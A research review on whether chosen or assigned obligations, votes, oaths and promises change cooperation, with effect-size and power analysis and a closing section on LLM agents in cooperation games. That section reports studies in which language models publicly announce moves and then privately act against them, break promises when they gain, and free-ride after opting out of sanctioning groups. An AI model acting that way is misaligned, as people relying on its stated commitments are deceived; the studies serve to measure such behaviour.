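Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei ran a second experiment, with 216 students at the University of York, in which they overrode nobody's vote. The students had 20 minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could, and were free to browse the internet instead. They did this first for a fixed payment of 8 pounds, then again in groups of three, for either 8 pounds or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups chose the type of payment by majority vote, and the computer chose at random for the rest, without a vote. No student's earnings depended on the others' answers.

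| Payment | Average correct answers, chosen by vote | The same, reweighted | Average correct answers, chosen by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.3 | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Per answer | 47.8 | 44.6 | 41.0 |

Students paid per answer solved 6.8 more problems if their group had voted to be paid that way, a significant difference. But a student needed more than 32 correct answers to earn more than 8 pounds, so payment per answer appealed to people who were good at adding. They made up 77 per cent of the groups that voted for it, compared with 56 per cent of all voters. After reweighting to correct for this, the difference fell to 3.5 answers and was no longer significant.

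The researchers suggest that voting may work partly by changing what people expect of one another. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fine, a player who becomes more confident in her partner has more reason to cooperate, and her cooperation then encourages others. In the adding task, a student's earnings don't depend on what the others do, so this process can't start.

The two experiments fit that explanation, but they don't establish it. The result from York is too imprecise to rule out an effect, since it is compatible with anything from 2 fewer correct answers to 9 more. Voting also had little room to increase effort, because students whom the computer assigned to payment per answer spent an average of 7 seconds browsing the internet, compared with 458 seconds for those on fixed pay. And because nobody had asked the students to solve more problems, those who worked less were not breaking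 any rule or letting anyone down.

Results from other work-like tasks are mixed. Kamei (2023), in *Free riding democracy and sacrifice in the workplace*, notes that recent studies using such tasks suggest that democracy itself may not have strong effects. Yet Sausgruber, Sonntag and Tyran, in *Disincentives from Redistribution*, found that taxing people's work and redistributing the money discouraged work much less when people had voted for it than when it was imposed. They think people saw the redistribution they had voted for as more legitimate. However, redistribution links people's earnings, so expectations could still matter. For instance, people might work harder when they think others are not living off their taxes.

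Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei also mention an experiment by Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews (2014) in which voting did make people more productive. Participants chose between sharing revenue and competing in a tournament, and under both schemes a person's pay depended on how others performed. This supports the idea that voting matters more when people's earnings depend on each other.

Experimenters could directly test whether expectations explain why people behave differently under chosen and imposed rules by asking people under each kind of rule, before they act, what they expect others to do. If people with the same expectations behaved the same way under both kinds of rule, expectations would probably explain the difference.

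### Mild sanctions and shared resources

Tyran and Feld (2006) studied a public goods game in which the sanction against free-riders was too mild to make free-riding unprofitable. According to Markussen and Tyran, the sanction raised contributions much more when groups had voted for it than when the experimenters imposed it. The sanction is closer to an obligation than the fine at Brown, because a selfish player would ignore it whatever she expected others to do.

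Tyran and Feld thought that signalling probably explained their result, and Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman point out that selection could also contribute. Galbiati and Vertova's experiment in Siena showed that imposed rules with weak penalties do not always fail.

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010) let group members punish or reward each other directly. Contributions rose more when the group had voted for these powers than when the experimenters had imposed them. Selection is a particular concern here because the powers do nothing unless people use them, and people who vote for punishment may be more willing to punish. Groups that chose the powers could therefore contribute more because they used them more, even if voting made nobody feel more obliged to contribute.

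DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015) studied voting and enforcement in a task where people drew on a shared resource. They called the effects "synergistic", meaning that voting and enforcement together increased people's own motivation to cooperate more than they would separately. One possible reason is that a vote can persuade people a rule is fair, but they will follow it only if they trust that others can't exploit them. If so, an experiment with voting but no enforcement may find little effect even though voting matters.

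Two other experiments described by Markussen and Tyran point to signalling. Jensen and Markussen (2021) had groups vote on the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and found that voting helped much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. In a large group, the result of a vote reveals less about each player's partner. In an experiment by Messer and colleagues (2007), voting on whether to play a public goods game raised contributions only if people could also talk and make non-binding promises.

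If voting works only by raising expectations about the current game, its effect should fade when people move on to another game. Kamei tested this, using random override of votes to control for selection. People who had chosen a rule democratically stayed more cooperative in a later setting without a vote. Voting may have changed how they felt about cooperating, but they had also just experienced more cooperation and may have expected it to continue.

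### Where imposed rules did as well or better

When Vollan and colleagues (2017) repeated Tyran and Feld's Swiss experiment in China, they found the opposite result. People cooperated more under imposed rules than under rules chosen by vote. Markussen and Tyran take this as a sign that culture influences whether people think a vote makes a rule legitimate. In a society that emphasises hierarchy, people may respect a rule more when it comes from an authority.

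That is plausible, but a comparison between two countries can't show which of their differences is responsible. Results from other countries don't split neatly between democratic and authoritarian societies. In Uganda, groups cooperated more when they had elected the person who could punish free-riders than when the experimenters had picked that person at random, but an observational study in Liberia found no benefit from democracy.

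Markussen and Tyran list about two dozen papers that report a benefit from democratic choice and 11 with mixed or statistically insignificant results. They conclude that the benefit has not been established as a general pattern. Comparing the number of papers on each side is not a reliable way to weigh the evidence, because some of the positive studies don't separate the effect of voting from the effects of selection and signalling, and some of the others may have been too small to detect an effect.

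Two of the 11 papers are especially relevant to obligations because they concern minimum contributions to a public good. Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016) asked whether imposing a minimum has a hidden drawback, and Martinsson and Persson (2019) asked whether it matters how a minimum is introduced. Neither found clear evidence that democratic choice made a difference.

### Changed payoffs and obligations

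The best-controlled evidence for an effect of choice comes from the experiment at Brown, but the students there were never obliged to cooperate. The instructions called the two actions 1 and 2 and did not mention fines or taxes. A student who defected under the new payoffs broke no rule and earned 48 points instead of 60 if her partner cooperated.

The result therefore shows that people may respond differently to the same incentives depending on whether their group chose them. If the same is true of obligations, the irrelevance version of the claim, which holds that choice plays no part in how obligations work, is false. But choice could matter more or less for obligations than for incentives. An imposed request might work better than an imposed fine because people are used to doing as they are told. Or choice might matter more for a request, because someone who doesn't feel bound by it has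 no other reason to comply.

A sanction too mild to deter anyone is a better test of voting's effect, because the penalty can't explain why a selfish person would comply. Experiments with such sanctions found a large benefit from voting in Switzerland but the reverse in China.

### A group's vote and a member's consent

Suppose three of four flatmates vote to ban music after ten, and the fourth votes against. The group chose the ban, but it is an assigned obligation for the fourth flatmate because she did not choose it. Her position also differs from that of someone who was never asked, because she voted and lost.

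Nearly a quarter of the Brown students in groups that voted for the fine had voted against it. Comparing all the players under a chosen fine with all those under an imposed one therefore shows the effect of letting the group decide, averaged over members who wanted the fine and members who didn't. It doesn't compare people who consented with people who did not.

Losing a vote can make people less cooperative. Markussen and Tyran describe a public goods experiment by Gallier (2020) in which voting on a mild sanction raised cooperation among its supporters and lowered it equally among the opponents they outvoted, leaving no significant effect overall. Several other studies also found that voting had no benefit or did harm, especially among outvoted minorities. The opponents at Brown showed no such drop in cooperation, but they were few and had voted in secret.

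If the flatmates had agreed to settle the matter by voting, it is reasonable to say that the fourth flatmate consented, because by taking part she accepted that the majority would decide. On Gilbert's account, such an agreement could be a joint commitment that includes the losers. But the students in the laboratory had not agreed on majority rule. The experimenters made them vote, and nobody could opt out of the result.

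Even the winners of a vote have not consented in the way that someone who makes a promise has. A student who voted for the fine would have been subject to it anyway if enough others had wanted it. A person who promises to contribute takes on an obligation she would not otherwise have.

At Brown, people who had voted for the fine cooperated 82 per cent of the time when their group chose it, but 58 per cent of the time when it was imposed. In both cases, they got the rule they had voted for. If a person's own acceptance were enough to make a rule work better, supporters should have cooperated as much under the imposed fine as under the chosen one, unless having their votes ignored put them off.

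## How large the effects are, and what a finding of no difference shows

According to Hergueux and colleagues, an oath of honesty increased cooperation in a public goods game by 33 per cent. In Lyon, people lied less when an oath was voluntary than when it was mandatory, by about 20 percentage points. These figures don't show which effect was larger, because the first is a percentage increase in cooperation and the second is a percentage-point difference in lying.

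### Relative changes, points and standard deviations

A rise of 33 per cent is a relative change, so its size in percentage points depends on the starting level. People who contributed 30 per cent of their money without an oath would contribute 40 per cent with one, a gain of 10 points. If they started at 60 per cent, they would rise to 80, a gain of 20 points. A change given in points can also mislead, because a fall of 20 points nearly eliminates lying if 25 per cent of people lied before, but leaves most people lying if 95 per cent did.

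Relative changes also depend on which behaviour researchers count. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment in which one player sent another a message that could be false. When players could sign a truth-telling oath, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 per cent, a relative drop of 26.8 per cent, although the evidence for this fall was only suggestive. The same 15-point change raised the share of honest messages from 44 to 59 per cent, a relative increase of 34 per cent.

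The next table gives both measures for some of the results so far.

| Comparison | From | To | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying in Lyon (independent earnings): no oath, then mandatory oath | 92% | 74% | −18 | −20% |
| Lying in Lyon (independent earnings): mandatory oath, then voluntary oath | 74% | 53% | −21 | −28% |
| First movers who cooperated: no oath, then invited to swear to help others | 46% | 61% | +15 | +33% |
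| Cooperation at Brown: imposed fine, then chosen fine, corrected for the mix of voters | 48% | 61% | +13 | +27% |
| Share of tokens contributed in Siena: no minimum, then a minimum of 16 | 41.5% | 75% | +34 | +81% |

The mandatory oath in Lyon had a larger effect than the oath to help others in points, but a smaller one in relative terms. The required minimum in Siena had the largest effect by both measures, but that experiment had only 36 students in each condition.

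To combine results about tokens, lies and choices, researchers often use a standardised effect, which they call Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{difference between the two averages}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

The standard deviation measures how much individuals differ. If contributions have a standard deviation of 6 tokens, an obligation that raises the average contribution by 3 tokens has an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. Hedges' $g$ is a similar measure that corrects for small samples.

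A standardised effect does not translate directly into an amount of money or a number of people. A rise in cooperation from 45 to 55 per cent changes the behaviour of ten people in a hundred, and so does a rise from 5 to 15 per cent. But the first is about 0.2 standard deviations and the second about 0.34, because people differ less when nearly all of them do the same thing.

### What the published averages combine

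A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. The average is informative about obligations only if the studies tested them.

Communication has the largest average effect of those covered here. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effects and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for a weaker medium. The effect was also larger in bigger groups. An earlier meta-analysis of 35 years of social dilemma experiments (Sally, 1995) also found that communication increased cooperation.

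People who talk can promise to cooperate, but they can also explain the game, agree on a plan or get to like each other, so the figure of 1.01 includes much more than the effect of promises. It is still larger than the effects of money. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effects in social dilemmas, found that rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70.

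For honesty oaths, the published average is much smaller. *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024) found that oaths and pledges increased honesty by 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.36. The effect varied a lot from one oath to another, which the interval doesn't show because it describes only the uncertainty in the average.

Some papers give a lower average of 0.24, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.32. The published figure replaces this one, which comes from a 2023 preprint of the same meta-analysis. Zickfeld and colleagues cited the preprint in their 2023 paper on the effects of honesty oaths.

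Both figures are probably too high for a typical oath, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *Committed Dishonesty*, an early version of the meta-analysis by Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.32 in published studies and 0.08 in unpublished ones. The unpublished average was very imprecise, but statistical corrections for publication bias also reduce the overall estimate, to as little as 0.14. The 2023 paper also found an effect of about 0.13 in seven new experiments with 7,566 people, which the researchers had registered in advance to prevent selective reporting.

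None of these averages settles whether an oath works better when people choose it. The main features Zickfeld and colleagues recorded for the early version include the country, the size of the reward and the number of rounds, but not whether people could refuse the oath. The studies measured honesty, which can conflict with cooperation, as it did in Lyon. *Committed (dis)honesty* found that commitment to other people or groups reduced honesty by 0.17 standard deviations.

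### Twenty-one ways to word an oath

A much larger experiment tested 21 oaths on 21,506 online participants in the UK and the US to see how far an oath's effect depends on its wording (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*). The detailed results are in their preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024).

Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their income. The researchers taxed the reported income at 35 per cent and gave the tax to the Red Cross. People who underreported kept more money and faced no penalty. Each condition, including one with no oath, had about 1,000 people. The table shows some of the results.

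| Oath | People who underreported | Average share of income reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 82.3% |
| Plain declaration of honesty in the study | 27.5% | 85.0% |
| Declaration of honesty about income from the sorting task | 18.5% | 89.7% |
| Plain declaration, after a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% | 89.4% |
| Plain declaration, after a statement that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 22.2% | 88.2% |
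| Plain declaration, with a claim to be an honest person | 27.8% | 84.7% |
| Plain declaration, with a wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 28.8% | 82.7% |

With the best oath, the share of income people reported rose from 82.3 to 89.7 per cent, a relative increase of 9 per cent. The share they hid fell from 17.7 to 10.3 per cent, a relative decrease of 42 per cent. The researchers describe this as nearly halving tax evasion, yet they put the standardised effect at only 0.20. All these descriptions are accurate, but a reader who sees just one can easily get the wrong impression.

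Averaged over all 21 oaths, the effect was 0.09. Ten oaths, but not the plain one, had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers estimated with a model that these ten raised income reported by 4.5 to 8.5 points.

Picking the best of 21 results exaggerates its effect, because the top result is usually partly due to luck. When Zickfeld and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimate for the best oath fell from 8.5 points to 7.4. But the 10-point gap in underreporting between the best oath and the one about trust is too large to be explained by chance alone, even though these are the two extremes out of 21.

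Oaths that spelled out exactly what people should do, or that explicitly ruled out misreporting, tended to work well. Appeals to trust, empathy or character did little. The researchers' own predictions had almost no correlation with how the oaths ranked (0.07).

The oath that called misreporting forbidden combined a rule with a personal declaration. No group read the rule alone, so either part could have produced the effect. All 21 oaths were optional, although only about 2 per cent of participants continued without committing to one.

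How people take an oath may also matter. The best oath had an effect of 12.6 points when people retyped it and 5.0 when they ticked a box, but across all the oaths, retyping made almost no difference. *Honesty pledges*, by Peer, Mazar and colleagues, found in four experiments with over 5,000 people that copying out a pledge often reduced cheating, while just reading and agreeing to it was mostly ineffective.

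Differences in wording can distort comparisons between assigned and chosen obligations. Suppose one group reads "You must report your income from the task honestly" and another can choose to declare "I will be honest in this study". If the first group is more honest, that could be because its instruction mentions income. To test the effect of choice, an experimenter has to give both groups the same words and have them respond in the same way.

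### Why finding no difference doesn't show equality

An experiment that finds no significant difference between assigned and elected obligations may just have been too small to detect one.

Suppose 50 per cent of people cooperate under an assigned obligation and 60 per cent under a chosen one. An experimenter who puts 50 people in each condition would have only about a one in six chance of finding a significant difference. If both groups happened to cooperate at 55 per cent, her data would still be compatible with an advantage of almost 20 percentage points for either kind of obligation, so she couldn't conclude that choice doesn't matter.

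Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. For two cooperation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For rates of 50 and 60 per cent, the formula gives about 385.

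This assumes that people decide independently, which members of a group don't do once they have seen each other's choices. If one member of a group defects, the others may follow, so four people in one group provide less information than four strangers. With groups of size $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between members' behaviour, the experimenter has to multiply the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1.9, so she needs about 730 people in each condition, or 183 groups.

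| True cooperation rates | Independent people per condition | People per condition in groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 170 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 730 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2,970 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many participants. The voting experiment at Brown had 276 students in its original sessions, and the one at York had 216. Studies of that size can detect a large effect of choice but will often miss a modest one.

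A related mistake is to conclude that a chosen obligation works better than an assigned one because only the chosen one had a significant effect. Researchers have to compare the two directly to support that claim. Ten of the 21 oaths did significantly better than no oath, and the plain oath did not, but none of the ten did significantly better than the plain oath after the correction for multiple comparisons.

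### Testing for equality

Researchers who want to show that two effects are about equal can use an equivalence test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 5 percentage points. They then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

Suppose 55 per cent of people cooperate under an assigned obligation and 56 per cent under a chosen one. With 200 independent people in each condition, the interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 9 points. The difference isn't significant, but the experiment hasn't shown equivalence either, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 people in each condition, the interval runs from about −3 to just under 5 points, which is narrow enough to show equivalence.

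A difference can also be real but too small to matter. In the study of 21 oaths, people reported slightly more of their income if they took the oath just before reporting it than if they took it before the sorting task. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, which was statistically significant but also significantly smaller than 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers considered worth detecting.

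The result depends on this threshold, which researchers should set before they see the data. Zickfeld and colleagues used 0.15 for the 21 oaths, or about 5 points of income reported, while the early version of the meta-analysis used 0.20. The abstract of *Reward, punishment, and cooperation* calls the effects of rewards and punishments "statistically equivalent", but they differ by 0.19, which would fail an equivalence test with a threshold of 0.15.

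Showing equivalence takes even more people than detecting a difference. If the true cooperation rates were both 50 per cent, an experimenter would need about 1,700 independent people in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a difference of 5 points. With groups of four and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the number rises to about 3,250. Ruling out such a difference would support the strong version of the claim, that assigned obligations have the same effect as chosen ones, but not the irrelevance version, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as they did in Gallier's voting experiment.

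### Effects that fade

Many of these effects come from decisions people made within minutes of learning about an obligation. In Bonn, the effect of a high requirement on a pair's total contribution was about three times as large in the first round as it was on average over all ten rounds.

Honesty oaths seem to show the opposite pattern. In the early version of the meta-analysis, their average effect was 0.18 when people could lie once and 0.35 when they could lie repeatedly. This difference could arise even if repetition doesn't make oaths stronger. When people report a single die roll, much of the variation between them is luck. Averaging ten rolls removes most of that variation, which reduces the standard deviation and so increases the standardised effect. If luck were the only source of variation, an oath that lowered the average report by 0.3 would have an effect of 0.18 with one roll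 and 0.56 with ten.

The best direct evidence on how long a pledge's effect lasts comes from Peer and colleagues, who had people do two tasks with a short delay between them. The effect of reading a pledge faded, while the effect of copying it out lasted longer. Repeating the pledge helped restore its effect. Because the delay was short, the study provides little evidence about an oath that someone takes once, at the start of a career.

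### Small sums

Participants in the study of 21 oaths earned an average of 49 pence from the sorting task, and being honest cost them about 17 pence. Someone who keeps an oath when it costs 17 pence might break it if keeping it would cost a month's wages. Woike and Kanngiesser found that promises still worked when the amounts were ten times larger, though slightly fewer people kept their promises. The early version of the meta-analysis found no clear overall relationship between the size of the reward and the effect of commitment, but few of its studies offered more than 20 dollars.

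Field trials involve larger sums, and their results are mixed. Peer and colleagues describe a 12-month trial in which Britain's tax authority showed businesses an honesty declaration before they filled in a digital tax return. The authority reported 200 million pounds in extra revenue from 1.5 million businesses, about 130 pounds each. But the declaration also mentioned financial penalties and prosecution, so fear of punishment may explain part of the increase. In Guatemala, a declaration on a tax website had no detectable effect. In another study, students who signed a declaration before an exam seem to have cheated more, possibly because it made them think cheating was common.

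### Who takes part

About three quarters of the participants in the early version of the meta-analysis were undergraduates, and none of its studies used a representative sample. Oaths had an average effect of 0.40 in North America and 0.14 in Western Europe. The studies in the two regions differed in other ways too, so the gap may not be due to culture.

An oath may have less effect on people who are already honest, because they have less room to improve. In the study of 21 oaths, women reported 88 per cent of their income on average and men 83 per cent. The oaths had a larger effect on men, which the researchers attribute to many women already reporting everything. Similarly, an obligation may do little for students who already cooperate and much more for a group in which most people free-ride, provided that the free-riders respond to obligations at all.

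## Whether the human results can guide expectations about AI systems

Suppose a company runs many AI agents that share a computing budget, and it writes a rule requiring each of them to leave some for the others. The human experiments might seem to show that the rule will help, even though the agents never agreed to it. That inference has four premises:

1. Assigned obligations raise cooperation among people.
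2. The mechanism behind this does not need consent.
3. AI systems have that mechanism, or one that works in a similar way.
4. The settings in which people use AI systems resemble the experiments.

If all four premises hold, obligations assigned to AI systems should raise their cooperation too. The experiments on required contributions support the first, at least for the early rounds of a game. They also give some support to the second, because participants gave more without having agreed to the requirement. But they did not test whether AI systems are enough like people, or whether an AI system's work is enough like a laboratory game.

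The conclusion could also be true for a reason unrelated to people. Nearly all the relevant studies concern large language models, which developers train to follow instructions. A model may therefore follow a rule it reads just as it follows a request to write in French. The company's rule would then work, but the human experiments would not be the reason to expect it.

### What a model would need to share with people

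The human experiments did not establish how much people follow assigned rules because they respect the rules, because they expect others to comply, or because they want to please the experimenter. A model could resemble people in one of these ways but not the others.

The human results can guide expectations about a model only if it responds to the same changes in the same way, whether or not it feels anything. In the red-light experiment, people followed the rule less often after watching six others break it. A model that obeyed no matter how many others disobeyed would be complying for a different reason, and it would keep complying in groups where people stop.

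The best argument for a shared mechanism is that models learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which people keep promises, follow rules and resent free-riders. A system that learns to continue such writing may also learn to act as the people in it would. However, that writing also contains many broken promises, and developers then train models to be helpful assistants, which does not necessarily make them behave like typical people. The argument makes a shared mechanism plausible enough to test, and researchers have begun doing so by having models play games already used in experiments with people.

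### Similar averages, different decision rules

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with nine language models released for anyone to run. Each player had a fixed place in a network and played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours over many rounds. If two neighbours cooperated, each earned 7 units. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything.

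The nine models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers picked the one closest to the human average, a version of Meta's Llama 4, and compared it with people in more detail. They used two networks, a grid in which every player had about four neighbours and another in which players had between 2 and 16. They also ran versions in which the neighbours changed every round.

| Network | People: average cooperation | Model: average cooperation | People: spread between individuals | Model: spread between individuals |
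|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% | 17 points | 7 points |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% | 16 points | 15 points |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% | 24% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32% | 36% | 21 points | 9 points |

Cooperation among the copies of the model fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was mostly smaller among the copies than among people, and the copies adjusted differently to their neighbours' previous choices. Replacing a fifth of the copies with players who chose at random brought some of the results closer to the human ones, but did not correct the difference in how the copies responded to their neighbours.

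The similarity in averages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the model for that similarity. Among nine models, one was likely to come fairly close.

Two groups that cooperate equally often can respond differently to a new obligation if their members follow different decision rules. Suppose both groups cooperate 40 per cent of the time, but members of the first cooperate as often as they expect others to, while members of the second cooperate at the same rate whatever they expect. If a new obligation leads everyone to expect 60 per cent cooperation, the first group rises to 60 per cent and the second stays at 40. An observer who had seen only the averages would have predicted the same response from both.

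Okada, Garg and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a task about risk (*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, 2026). Two partners each chose a position on a scale along which both reward and danger increased, and the midpoint of their choices determined the outcome for both. The researchers compared 764 people with 800 copies of Llama 3.3, which they had told to be cautious, neutral or bold. Both people and models moved towards their partner's preference, but only people detectably responded to their partner's latest move. Among 100 copies given no such description, attitudes to risk varied about half as much as among people.

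Models can also respond to the right features of a game, but too rigidly. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had six models play a prisoner's dilemma that people had played. People had cooperated 9 per cent of the time when there was no chance of another round and 38 per cent when the chance was three in four. The models also cooperated more when the game might continue, but they were less sensitive than people to changes in the situation. The same models played rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with predictable habits. Against one of these programs, people won about 6 more rounds than they lost on average, while the models lost about 6 more than they won.

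The best reply to these findings is that the inference requires models to resemble people only in how they respond to obligations. If people obey a rule mostly out of respect for it, a model that also obeys rules by default could react in much the same way, even if it is poor at reciprocity. This is a fair reply about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't help predict the effect's size or duration, because both depend on how players react when others break the rule.

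### Which model is in the game

A study of one model may say little about another. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* reports how often six models cooperated in a public goods game with copies of themselves, without communication or a manager. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Cooperation rate | Average contribution out of 20 tokens |
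|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek | 64% | 8.4 |
| Grok | 16% | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0 |

An obligation could not have raised Claude's cooperation rate, but it could have raised Claude's contribution, which was only half of what Claude had. It could have raised both measures for Qwen.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, the computer scientist Emanuel Tewolde describes much lower cooperation in CoopEval, a set of experiments in which six models played one another and made more than 50,000 decisions. When nothing in the game encouraged cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 on a scale where 0 is the outcome if everyone defects and 1 is the outcome if everyone cooperates. Tewolde reports that the only model that sometimes cooperated in these games was GPT-4o, one of the near-perfect cooperators in the table above. The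 lower figure could be due to the newer models, but the games and the scoring were also different. With results this far apart, a general statement about how "AI systems" cooperate would mean little.

Models also differ in how they respond to norms. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, simulated 225 residents who could move between nine neighbourhoods. Moving to a crowded area could benefit a resident but make the city as a whole worse off. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly favoured the individual resident, but acted more for the group when residents could post and "like" messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models favoured the group with or without the board. However, the researchers had instructed every resident to consider both its own welfare and the city's, so Gemini and the DeepSeek models may have been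 following that instruction rather than showing a disposition of their own.

### Assigned and elected obligations for a model

In the human games, money tempts people to defect. A model has no use for money, so the incentive to defect usually comes from another instruction in the prompt. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues told their players to earn as many units as possible. If the prompt also requires a contribution of 16 tokens, the two instructions conflict, and the model's choice shows which one takes priority. This differs from a person weighing a rule against her own interests. But the games may resemble real use in this respect, because companies often give their systems conflicting instructions, such as telling a purchasing agent to get the lowest price and also not to mislead sellers.

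Every obligation in a prompt is also an instruction. This is partly true of the human experiments too, although the instructions in Siena stressed that students could contribute any amount. An experimenter could give a model the Siena wording and compare its contributions with those it makes when simply told to contribute 16 tokens. Without that comparison, a rise in contributions would not show that the model treats obligations differently from other instructions.

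Developers can also train a model to follow a rule even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This is closer to a person's upbringing than to reading a rule in a laboratory. The human experiments measured what adults did in the hour after they learned of an obligation, so they offer even less guidance about rules that models acquire in training.

Chosen obligations raise a different problem. An experimenter can ask a model whether it accepts a rule and let it refuse, but the model may say yes because its training favoured agreeable answers or because the wording of the question invited a yes. People also agree out of politeness, as some of those who swore to help others may have done. But if a small change in wording turned most of a model's acceptances into refusals, it would be hard to treat its acceptance as a choice in any useful sense.

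Selection also works differently in AI systems. A thousand runs of one model on one prompt begin in the same state and differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. The model therefore can't have a more cooperative character in the runs where it accepts a rule than in those where it refuses. Something like selection can still arise if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because reasoning that happens to emphasize fairness may lead it both to accept the rule and to cooperate later.

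Selection effects occur among models much as they do among people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models in a public goods game could choose whether to join a group whose members could punish free-riders. Older kinds of model mostly joined, while most models trained to reason at length before answering tended to stay out, and they free-rode more. A researcher who looked only at the models that joined would see high cooperation and might wrongly conclude that choosing the rules had caused it.

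### Promises handed to models and promises they make

Two related studies tested whether models keep their word. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each of nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had publicly announced a certain move, though the researchers had picked the announcement. The model then chose its real move in private. Across six games, each played once with three to five players, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases.

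The 56.6 per cent figure includes broken promises that were not defections, because the researchers went through every possible announcement, including selfish ones. A model that had "announced" a contribution of nothing and then contributed everything also counted as breaking its promise. The models broke promises most readily when they stood to gain, and in games with only two options they took more than 70 per cent of those opportunities. Most of their written reasoning contained no acknowledgement that they were breaking a promise, according to a model used to judge it.

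Shi and colleagues suggest that models which abandon promises assigned to them by others would probably also abandon their own. This assumes that choosing a promise has no effect on whether one keeps it, which the human experiments give reason to doubt. A person might ignore a promise that someone else made in her name and still keep every promise she made herself.

In the companion study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put five copies of the same model in a group for ten rounds. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement and then acted. The next table shows the games in which each model acted against its announcements least and most often.

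| Model | Least often | Most often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (reward depends on the lowest effort in the group) | 96.7% (diners split the bill equally) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (reward depends on the lowest effort in the group) | 61.9% (one member must pay a cost or all lose) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing from a shared lake) | 98.6% (a bar that is enjoyable only if under half go) |

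Again, players sometimes broke their word and still cooperated. In the restaurant game, a group earns the most if everyone orders the cheap meal. Copies of Llama announced that they would order the expensive one, then nearly always ordered the cheap one and earned close to the maximum. Copies of GPT-5.2 broke their word just as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned a third less.

Promises in the human game in Zurich lost their effect over ten rounds. In the public goods game with AI players, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and at most 10 per cent by the end. The rate of broken promises doesn't show whether the models raised their contributions to match their announcements, which would be the reverse of the human pattern, or just announced small contributions and then made them.

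The two studies used different models and different numbers of rounds, so comparing them can't show whether models keep their own promises better than assigned ones. Both studies also had an announcement before every move, so neither measured what the models would have done without one. The evidence that promises affect people comes from comparing what people do with and without a promise. No published experiment appears to have given models the same obligation and varied only whether they could decline it.

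### Signs that choice matters to a model

The closest evidence concerns attitudes. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then to disregard the essay and rate him. They ordered the model to write one kind of essay in half the runs, and in the other half said it was free to choose but that one kind would be more useful to them. The 900 runs included some with essays on an unrelated topic.

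The ratings that followed favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 1.8 standard deviations when the model was ordered to write them, and by 2.3 when it was given a nominal choice. Another model graded the essays and rated those written by choice as no better and no more one-sided.

At face value, GPT-4o was more sensitive to choice than people are. In the large replication by Vaidis and colleagues, a reminder that writing was voluntary made no significant difference to attitudes. GPT-4o behaved the way older research describes people, and a model could have learned that pattern from that research. Lehr and colleagues did not test this explanation. Also, only one of the two prompts explained why a particular essay would be useful, so the mention of a choice was not the only difference between them.

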